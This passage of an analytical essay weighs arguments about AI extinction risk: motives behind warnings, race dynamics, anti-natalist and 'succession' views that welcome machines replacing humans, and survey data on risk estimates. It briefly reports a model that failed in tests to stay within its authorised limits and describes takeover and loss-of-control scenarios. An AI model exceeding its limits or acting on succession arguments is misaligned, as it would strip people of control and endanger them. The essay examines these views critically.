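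Nobody knows how often greed motivates warnings about AI, but there is some evidence. Chiang was tempted by the idea that technology companies had invented the danger to distract people from how they sold users' data to advertisers. He rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who ran Facebook and so had a strong motive to distract people, was fairly complacent about AI. This is a good way to test a theory about motives, although one executive is a small sample. According to If Anyone Builds It, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence shortly before he helped found OpenAI, when he had no chatbot to advertise. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, also suspect that in 2015 some executives raised tens of millions of dollars by telling worried donors that AI could end the world. They believe strongly in the danger themselves,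 so they had no obvious reason to invent this.

One of the four researchers who argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms is a vice president at Google, and the other three are academics. Their article opposes regulating AI as strictly as nuclear weapons, and Google would lose money if governments did so. Anyone who ignores Altman's warnings because of his job should also give less weight to reassurance from Google and judge the article by its reasons. One reason is that AI still depends on people for its electricity and chips, and the researchers' jobs don't affect whether that is true.

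### Warnings that cost something

A warning is more convincing if the speaker gives something up to make it, because people are less likely to make sacrifices for a claim they don't believe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a sales pitch.

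When someone gives up money to warn of a danger, that is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right. In a large company, a few people may reach an alarming conclusion even if there is no danger. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm if AI is safe and a one in 100 chance if it is not. Even if AI is safe, there is a 95% chance that at least one employee will resign. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that AI is unsafe should therefore raise that to only about 5.2% on learning that at least one had resigned. Thirty resignations would be far stronger evidence, because only about three would be expected if AI were safe.

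Companies can also back a warning by giving up revenue from a product. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A company is unlikely to give up months of sales just to seem important, so this is good evidence that its managers saw a problem. But the problem need not have been a risk of extinction. A model that exceeds its instructions could also delete a customer's files, and fear of lawsuits would be reason enough to hold it back. A short delay also costs much less than a cancellation, so it is weaker evidence of serious concern. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse, then released it nine months later. Some critics had called the delay a publicity stunt.

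People with no money at stake avoid the charge of greed, but they can have other motives. A professor may enjoy the attention, and a campaigner who has predicted disaster for twenty years would find it painful to change her mind. Some people without a financial stake think the danger is small, and they deserve the same hearing as those who think it is large.

These people's opinions are also stronger evidence if they reached them separately. Suppose ten experts studied the question independently, and each was twice as likely to warn of danger in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Their warnings together would raise a 5% estimate of the probability of danger to 98%. If all ten had simply accepted the same book's argument, their warnings would add little to it, and the estimate might rise only to 9.5%.

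### Whether greed explains the race

Yudkowsky and Soares think greed only partly explains why AI company executives who believe their own warnings would keep building AI. They point out that inventors have often harmed themselves out of enthusiasm. For example, Max Valier, an Austrian who built rocket-powered cars and planes, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded.

Yudkowsky and Soares think many AI developers are too optimistic and have grown used to extreme risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. The low end of Amodei's estimate, 10%, is 10,000 times as high. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't reassured that his figure is a personal guess while engineers calculate theirs. People can get used to needless danger even when they have little to gain from it. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted death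 rates over a hundred times higher than today's because the rates looked good compared with those for surgery. Anaesthetists later cut these deaths with a simple set of monitoring standards.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some executives don't quite believe what they say. Before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in this and conclude that he probably wasn't picturing his friends dead, though they admit that they are guessing. A calm voice is weak evidence of disbelief, since surgeons also speak calmly about operations that may kill their patients. Richards and colleagues similarly suggest that most AI researchers keep working because they see extinction as a remote possibility. But someone could expect a disaster and still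 keep working if she thought that stopping would not prevent it.

Anthropic gives roughly that reason for its own work. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, the company says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Musk, who started his own AI company after years of warning about AI, said in June 2025 that it was happening with or without him, so he would rather take part than watch.

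This reasoning can be sound only if joining the race doesn't make it much more dangerous. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its careless rival a 20% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk is 15%. But competition may make both companies hurry. If that adds four percentage points to each company's risk, the average risk is 19% and joining still helps. If it adds six, the average risk is 21% and staying out would have been safer. The rival may also believe that it is the more careful company, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

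Curiosity and hope are probably also part of the explanation. Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. After giving his estimate of the risk, Amodei stressed the 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. An executive can want to cure cancer, beat a rival and become a billionaire at the same time. Whatever he wants most, he needs enormous sums for computers, so he has to please investors whether or not he is greedy.

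To separate these motives, we would have to see what people do when circumstances change. Someone who only wants money should stop if AI becomes unprofitable, while a curious scientist might go on without pay. Someone who builds AI only because others will build it anyway should want an agreement that stops everyone. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares complained that developers who said they had to beat China did not even raise the idea of a treaty. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development and for countries to cooperate, and Altman agreed that they needed to "pace the frontier", according to the news agency ANI.

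Both people who felt trapped in a race and market leaders who wanted to keep newcomers out would make such a proposal, so the terms they accept will be better evidence of their motives than the proposal itself. A company that mainly wants safety should agree to limits on its own most powerful models, while one that mainly wants to protect its position should prefer rules that are expensive for everyone else.

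## Whether humanity deserves to survive

Some people who blame greed for the AI race also doubt that such a greedy species deserves to survive. They may well believe the warnings about AI, since anyone who thinks people are selfish and careless has good reason to expect them to build dangerous machines. But they would mind extinction less than other people would, so they may tolerate a risk that others would make large sacrifices to reduce.

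How much less he should mind depends on what he counts. Let D stand for what living people would lose by dying early, F for the good that later generations would enjoy and create, and A for the harm that humanity would go on doing to animals and the rest of nature. If one scale could measure all of these, the loss from a disaster that killed everyone and spared the animals would be

D + F − A.

If people stopped having children, nobody would die early, and the loss would be only F − A. If D is 8, F is 20 and A is 25, in arbitrary units, humanity ending this way would be a gain of 5, while a disaster that killed everyone would be a loss of 3. So someone can have a very low opinion of humanity and still have good reason to stop AI from killing everyone. The best-known philosophers who doubt that humanity should continue also distinguish sharply between the two endings, though they don't use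 a calculation like this one.

### Benatar's misanthropic argument

The philosopher David Benatar is an anti-natalist, meaning he thinks it is wrong to have children. *Better Never to Have Been* (Benatar, 2006) argues that coming into existence always harms the person who is born. This argument comes from pity for the child. In *'We Are Creatures That Should Not Exist'*, Benatar (2015) notes that about 40% of British men and 37% of British women develop cancer at some point, and calls it reckless to impose such odds on anyone.

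He also has a misanthropic argument, which is about the harm the child will do to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in three steps:

- We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and will probably continue to.
- Humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
- We therefore have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

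Benatar supports the second step with a long list of massacres and tortures, but his largest figures concern animals. People slaughter more than 63 billion land animals and kill about 104 billion aquatic animals a year, which is more than 20 for every person alive. Fishing nets catch another 5 billion unwanted sea creatures. The average meat-eater eats at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. He also cites environmental damage, including pollution, global warming and the destruction of rainforests.

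To defend the first step, Benatar imagines breeders who create a new kind of animal as destructive as humans are. Nearly everyone would condemn them. The duty is only presumptive, so a good enough reason could override it, such as the good that people do. Benatar replies that this good would have to outweigh the harm to animals as well as to other people. It also cannot include benefits to future generations, because they would not exist if everyone did their duty. He accepts that one couple's child might do enough good to justify having her, but doubts that the couple could know this beforehand.

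Benatar argues that people should not have children, but not that they should kill anyone or even stop others from having children. He would welcome human extinction if it happened because nobody had children, but he rejects killing people to cause it, which he calls "speciecide". He argues that a person who never exists loses nothing, whereas dying harms people and murder violates the rights of those who would rather live. He also told The Ethics Centre that anti-natalists should oppose ecofascism.

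Some critics object that if life is as bad as Benatar thinks, death might seem a benefit. Benatar answers that death deprives people of whatever good their lives still hold and also annihilates them. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, calls the question unresolved. But even someone who would be better off dead has a right not to be murdered.

### May's tragedy

The American philosopher Todd May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, suggests tentatively that extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He compares humanity to a tragic hero such as King Lear, who does something terribly wrong but keeps our sympathy. Humanity's wrongs are climate change, the spread of a growing population into wild habitats, and factory farming. But people also bring art, science and a capacity for wonder to the planet, which would vanish with them.

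To weigh art and science against the suffering of animals, May asks how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare, and answers that even one innocent life would be too many. If a terrorist planted a bomb in the Louvre, few of us would want the rescuers to save the paintings and leave the visitors. May infers that art and science can't make up for the suffering of billions of animals, unless human lives matter enormously more than animal lives.

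The Shakespeare example is a doubtful test, since people may refuse to sacrifice someone for a play simply because they think killing is wrong. Governments fund theatres with money that could have bought ambulances, and few people object that this leads to deaths. The Louvre example avoids this problem because the rescuers would not kill anyone. But May's examples of what would be lost in extinction are mostly humanity's finest achievements. He says little about the ordinary happiness of the people who would have lived, and someone who counts it could reach the opposite conclusion.

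May does not ask whether humans deserve to die out, which he calls a separate question. He is still tentative in a passage from his later book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, quoted on the philosophy blog Delight Springs (2026). Given what people are doing to other creatures, he writes, it is perhaps "not so crazy" to consider whether the world would be better off without us.

He has no final answer to whether people now alive should end their lives to spare animals. He thinks their case is very different from that of future people, because the living have much to lose and would suffer, while preventing births makes nobody suffer in that way. This difference may not be enough to protect a meat-eater who will eat another thousand animals, since a theory that only adds up suffering might still favour her death. Benatar's appeal to rights protects her better, because it holds however many animals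 she eats.

### Dying out and being killed

Benatar distinguishes "dying-extinction", in which humanity dies out without being killed, from "killing-extinction". The philosopher Émile Torres reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) that the vast majority of people who think the world would be better without humans consider mass killing wrong. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, has the motto "May we live long and die out". Exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, which compares humanity to a cancer and calls for the murder of everyone.

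Dying out could be painful too. The last people might grow old with nobody to nurse them or produce their food. Benatar thinks their lives could be so miserable that it might be right to have a few more children and let the population shrink in stages.

Nearly all warnings about AI describe extinction by killing, so the arguments of Benatar and May are no reason to run that risk. An AI disaster might not help animals either. In one scenario that Torres describes, without endorsing it, a superintelligence kills everyone and then uses the atoms in their bodies for its own purposes. Such a machine would be unlikely to spare other animals. Anyone who would accept human extinction for the sake of other species would therefore need to know what the machines would do after people were gone.

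### Guilt and reform

People who say that humanity deserves to die are judging billions of individuals by what some of them have done. About 2.4 billion of those individuals are children, based on an estimate Torres cites that lead poisoning affects 800 million children, about a third of the total. Newborns have not started wars or eaten animals. Extinction would also kill survivors of the Rwandan genocide along with its perpetrators.

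People do not deserve to die for eating meat or burning fuel, even though almost every adult does one or the other and a misanthrope could therefore argue that the guilty are not a small minority. Even a just punishment for the adults would not excuse killing their children.

A second reply to the misanthrope is that people can change. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018), a response to May, asks why humans shouldn't just stop destroying the world. Benatar and May both assume that the harm will continue, and May sees no reason to think that the practices causing it will diminish soon. If he is right, waiting for reform would do terrible harm, because 50 more years of slaughter at the rate Benatar gives would kill more than three trillion land animals.

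Dying out would be slow, however. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If nobody had another child and eating habits stayed the same, those now alive would still eat about 2.5 trillion land animals over the rest of their lives. If people instead kept having children but gave up meat altogether in 30 years, the total would be about 1.9 trillion. Even someone who cares only about farm animals should therefore prefer reform if it could come that soon, though nobody can promise that it will. Delight Springs adds that we may owe it to the future of life to stay and clean up the mess we have made.

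### Machines as heirs

Some people who think poorly of humanity's record hope that something better will follow humans. Succession is the term for machines replacing humans when this is seen as acceptable or good. Its most eminent defender is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He includes humans enhanced by AI among the possible successors, so succession in his sense need not involve anyone's death.

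Sutton encourages people to think positively about this. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works, but designers will understand what they make and so be able to improve it. He thinks we can choose to see such machines as our offspring and take pride in them, or to be horrified. According to the abstract of one of his talks, in *The future of AI*, we should embrace the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

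Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, is another current defender. The page for his interview with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, describes the series' aim as asking how to define and create a "worthy successor". The word "worthy" implies that some machines would not be fit to replace us. Someone who holds this view has a strong reason to oppose a race in which the first company to finish decides what the successor is like.

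#### Whether it is inevitable

Sutton calls his four steps "clear and sure to happen". If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%. The last step is open to doubt because the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, though.

Even if succession is inevitable in the long run, it need not happen soon. If it took a thousand years, everyone now alive could die of other causes first. Inevitability would not make it good either, just as the fact that every patient will die one day does not excuse a nurse who poisons one.

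#### Whether it would be good

Sutton told Patel that humanity "has not had a super good track record", and that people who think the present is bad should be more open to change. Patel answered that Russians under the tsar also had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind of change before they agreed to it. He added that the Nazis were human, so he doubted that calling machines our offspring should reassure anyone.

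Machines may also inherit the faults that made us want to replace humanity. Today's chatbots learn mostly from human writing, including its lies and hatred. Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead. That might free it from some human prejudices, but experience doesn't necessarily teach kindness. Cats, for example, learn to hunt partly from experience.

A successor might also feel nothing at all. It could fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes while nobody enjoyed any of it. Suppose a machine civilisation would be V times as good as ours if its members had experiences, but worthless if they did not, and that the chance of their having experiences is c. Replacing us would then be an improvement on average only if

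c × V > 1.

To justify replacing us, a civilisation twice as good as ours would need at least an even chance of being conscious, before counting the people who died to make way for it. A defender could reply that intelligence or knowledge is valuable even if nobody feels anything, and Sutton seems to hold a similar view when he talks of cosmic stages. But many people would find it hard to see who benefits from a world without feeling.

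Benatar would judge the same machines differently. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* quotes him as saying it would be better if there were "no more conscious life". On that view, a successor that could feel would be another being that can suffer. So people who doubt humanity's value can want opposite things from AI.

#### Whether it would be fair

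A shopkeeper who retires and leaves her shop to her daughter has not been wronged. But if the daughter killed her to take over the shop, running it better would not justify the killing. Sutton seems to agree that consent matters, since he told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. But the world's eight billion people have not agreed to be replaced, and if most of them refused, Sutton would have to give up either his hope that succession will be voluntary or his claim that it is inevitable.

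He points out that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He also warns against feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first", and thinks it is aggressive to insist that the future go the way one wants. But a company that builds a successor is also imposing its preferred future on others. If most people have so little power, it is also hard to blame them for humanity's bad record.

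According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. This is a serious objection to controlling them if they can suffer or want things for themselves. But a freed slave's right to her own life doesn't give her a right to her former owner's, and developers who fear becoming slave-owners could decide not to build such systems.

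### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in the 1970s for ignoring the suffering of animals just because they are not human. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly used it against Elon Musk in an argument about AI. Musk said Page had called him a speciesist "for being pro-human" (Fortune, 2023). He repeated the story under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), he testified that OpenAI exists because of that remark.

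Musk told the court that his quarrel with Page happened in 2015. Business Insider reports that *The New York Times* also placed it in that year, at a party with several guests listening, but that Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. In the newspaper's account, Page described a "digital utopia" in which humans merge with intelligent machines and different forms of intelligence compete, while Musk thought the machines would wipe humanity out. Musk's testimony is good evidence that the two men clashed over AI, but he was giving his own side of the quarrel in a case against a competitor of his AI company, so it is poor evidence that Page would accept the death of everyone.

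The charge has some force against a person who thinks pain could never matter, however intense, if a machine felt it, but none against someone who just doesn't want machines to kill her. She can think that a dog's pain counts as much as her own and still refuse to let the dog kill her. Giving everyone's interests equal weight also means counting the interests of eight billion humans.

People also can't consistently condemn humanity for treating less intelligent animals as if they didn't matter and then welcome machines as our successors because they are more intelligent. If greater intelligence gave one species the right to push another aside, humans would have had a good excuse for what they did to animals.

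### How many people think this

Few people seem to want humanity to end. In surveys by the psychologist Matthew Coleman and colleagues, between 6.5% and 9% of respondents called human extinction good. These figures don't show how many were thinking of animals, machines or their own unhappiness, and people who call extinction good don't necessarily want AI to cause it.

Writers who condemn humanity may not literally want it to go extinct. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of the critic Adam Kirsch's book about such writers, notes that some seem to hope only for the collapse of the present civilisation. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists, who want all sentient life to end, but says that a related form of the view has become immensely influential through ideas popular in Silicon Valley. The claim about influence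 is the writer's impression, and no survey backs it up.

The question is difficult partly because people define "human" differently. Torres points out that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they are not biological. By that definition, machines could kill every living person without causing "human extinction". Two people who say they want to prevent extinction may therefore disagree about whether biological humans or their machine descendants have to survive.

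The evidence on whether AI researchers would welcome AI replacing humanity is mostly anecdotal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans. These questions don't measure approval. A researcher who answered 10% might dread that outcome or look forward to it, and one who thought succession would be bad for humans might still think it good overall. Some well-known experts, such as Sutton, defend succession, but how many others share their view is unknown. Even a few people who hold it could have a large influence if they ran the companies that build the most capable systems.

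The number might also grow. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that people will be drawn to beliefs that relieve the pain by describing humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This could plausibly explain why a programmer who fears what she is building, but doesn't want to give up her job, would come to hold such a belief. She could still be right, since true beliefs can also be comforting. Whether she is right depends partly on whether the machines would feel anything and whether the people they replaced had agreed.

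## From intuitions to probabilities and priorities

Someone who hopes for machine successors and someone who dreads them can still agree on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Researchers usually measure this belief by asking people for a probability. Few people have one ready, so they come up with one as they answer, and it depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

### How the answer format changes the number

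In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) estimated how likely various disasters were by 2100. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president.

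| Median estimate | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, as percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as odds | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Specialists | 6% | 3% |

The new format lowered the public's median estimate of the risk from AI by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. For a population of eight billion, that is the difference between 160 million expected deaths and about 270. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate of the risk.

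The follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages and also gave examples, so it can't show which change mattered more. People tend to answer a percentage scale with whole numbers from 1 to 99, whereas they mostly hear odds like "one in a million" in talk of lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but very unlikely might therefore write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. The examples may also have lowered the answers, since some described very rare events. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning.

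The specialists and superforecasters gave only percentages, so nobody knows how much their estimates would have changed if they had been asked for odds. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect on the specialists, because most of them had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, because they are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If asking for odds lowered the specialists' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate would be about 1 in 33,000.

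Odds can also mislead readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests giving the same risk in more than one way, for example as 5% and as five people in every hundred.

The wording of the question affects even experts' estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave each researcher one of three versions of its question about extinction. The median answer was 5% when the question was about any "future AI advances" and 10% when it was about human inability to control AI. But losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

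### Why informed people disagree

In the tournament, the specialists' median probability of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, although participants had four months to discuss their reasons and an incentive to share their best arguments.

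The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they differ. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes 22 participants, split between people concerned about AI and sceptics. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Again, neither group changed its forecasts much. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a collapse in population or well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm, although the two questions also described different outcomes.

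Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in public arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast, in episodes released from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break down the arguments and sort each speaker's premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. They then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for the premises at the root of each conflict.

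| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and expects well-behaved systems to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks systems will eventually modify themselves, and that nobody gets a second chance after an extinction.

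The study's 9,182 pairs of conclusions come from only 193 conclusions on one podcast. Speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Podcast guests who work on AI are also a poor guide to everyone else, because they may disagree only in their forecasts, while voters may also disagree about whether people not yet born matter morally. The analysis can't show which forecasts are right, because many guests can repeat the same bad argument.

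Experts may also differ because they have read different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites work by Field that found two camps. Experts who see AI as a tool people can control give a low p(doom), slang for the probability that AI ends or ruins humanity, while those who see it as an agent people can't control give a high one. Field attributes part of the disagreement to how well each expert knows the main arguments in AI safety. Knowing the arguments could make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to look them up.

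#### Whether a good record settles it

It is hard to settle the matter by trusting whoever forecasts best. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that forecasters learn slowly whether they were right about such risks, and that short-term events that would be good proxies are hard to find. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and that both beat educated members of the public. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI, which is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner than they did, but little evidence about whether such systems would be hostile or controllable.

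The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Taking a median works well when people err in different directions, but it would not correct an error that most forecasters share, such as overestimating or underestimating how much AI resembles earlier technologies.

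#### Newer forecasts

*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100. Its authors know of no one who has asked experts for the separate probabilities in the paper's model of how a catastrophe might happen. Two experts who both say 10% may therefore have different chains of events in mind.

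*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could change their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. They thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

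A "catastrophe" in this study could mean either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cost that much. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the million-death threshold, so the 21.5% figure should not be read as a chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, rather than frequencies checked against events.

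### What a lecture and 241 language models can tell us

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A physicist, Greg Kestin, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 of the roughly 180 people there estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

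That rise looks larger than it was because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Five of the seven ranges lay above 20%, while a single range, "under 5%", covered estimates as different as 4% and one in 30 million. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Researchers who answered a similar question without that assumption gave a median estimate of 5%.

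People who attend an event about a book with that title are probably more worried than most. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The survey therefore measured how far one event persuaded its audience. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have been worse at spotting weak arguments, but in either case the number of people who changed their minds is not evidence about what AI will do.

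Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' median answer was 10%. Nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with a range of 0% to 70% for the same share of the researchers' answers. When the models had to name the most likely cause, they chose loss of control 88% of the time and almost never chose deliberate misuse.

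This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts who had each studied the question alone, because the models learned from much of the same writing, which probably included published polls of experts, and developers then trained them further in how to answer. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Models that cost more to use, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might reflect a better understanding of AI, but it might equally reflect differences in what the models had read or how developers had trained them. Asking more models would measure their answers more precisely without adding evidence about the risk.

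### Why belief does not become priority

After the Harvard event, 96% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. That statement is easy to agree with because the world can have many priorities. People answer differently when they have to rank one problem above another.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies from 2022 to 2024 about extinction in general, with AI as only one possible cause. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese, a difference that could be due to chance. The same people also said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority, and the median answers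 were 30% in the US and 40% in China. This threshold was higher than their own estimate for 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese, so by their own standard extinction was not likely enough to make preventing it the highest priority.

Yet 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Since 71% gave numbers that contradicted that statement, at least a third must have done both. The median respondent also thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, which is more than $11 trillion a year and roughly what it spends on health care. These answers show that people care about preventing extinction, but they don't show what people would give up to prevent it.

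In a later study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues from 1, the most important, to 8.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving health care | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing the risk of extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing car crashes | 6.67 |

Participants were sharply split over extinction, which the average doesn't show. The ranks they gave it had a standard deviation of 2.73, the highest of the eight and above the 2.29 that an even spread across all eight places would give. Many participants must therefore have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom.

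#### Whether the ranking is a mistake

Someone can rank health care above extinction and still reason well about risk. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths over a century amounts to four million expected deaths a year. That is several times the number of road deaths, and participants did rank extinction above car crashes. But about 62 million people die every year, most of them from disease. Someone who counts only people alive today could reasonably put health care first, but extinction becomes far more important if she also counts the later generations who would never live.

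A threshold of 30% is harder to defend. Experts who want to prioritise preventing extinction usually think a much lower probability is enough, because so much is at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes that case with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Even a modest chance of a terrible enough disaster deserves attention, including when the probabilities are experts' rough judgements. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are far from tiny.

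No single threshold can be right for every danger, because a problem's priority also depends on what people can do about it. Money would be far better spent on a cheap programme that could halve a 0.1% risk than on a 30% risk that nobody could reduce. In the first American study, 92% of participants said humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce the risk. But they might still have believed that the reduction would be too small to be worth much, or that nobody knew which actions would work.

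#### Two attempts to change priorities

Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction more vivid. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be to make reducing that risk society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

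That change is small compared with the difference in scale. Someone who required a 50% chance for the city, and cared only about expected deaths, should require a chance 8,000 times lower for humanity, or about one in 16,000. The lower threshold also hardly affected what people wanted society to do. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour issues such as schools or hospitals) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), people who were asked the city question averaged 0.64 and those who weren't averaged 0.54, a difference that chance could easily explain.

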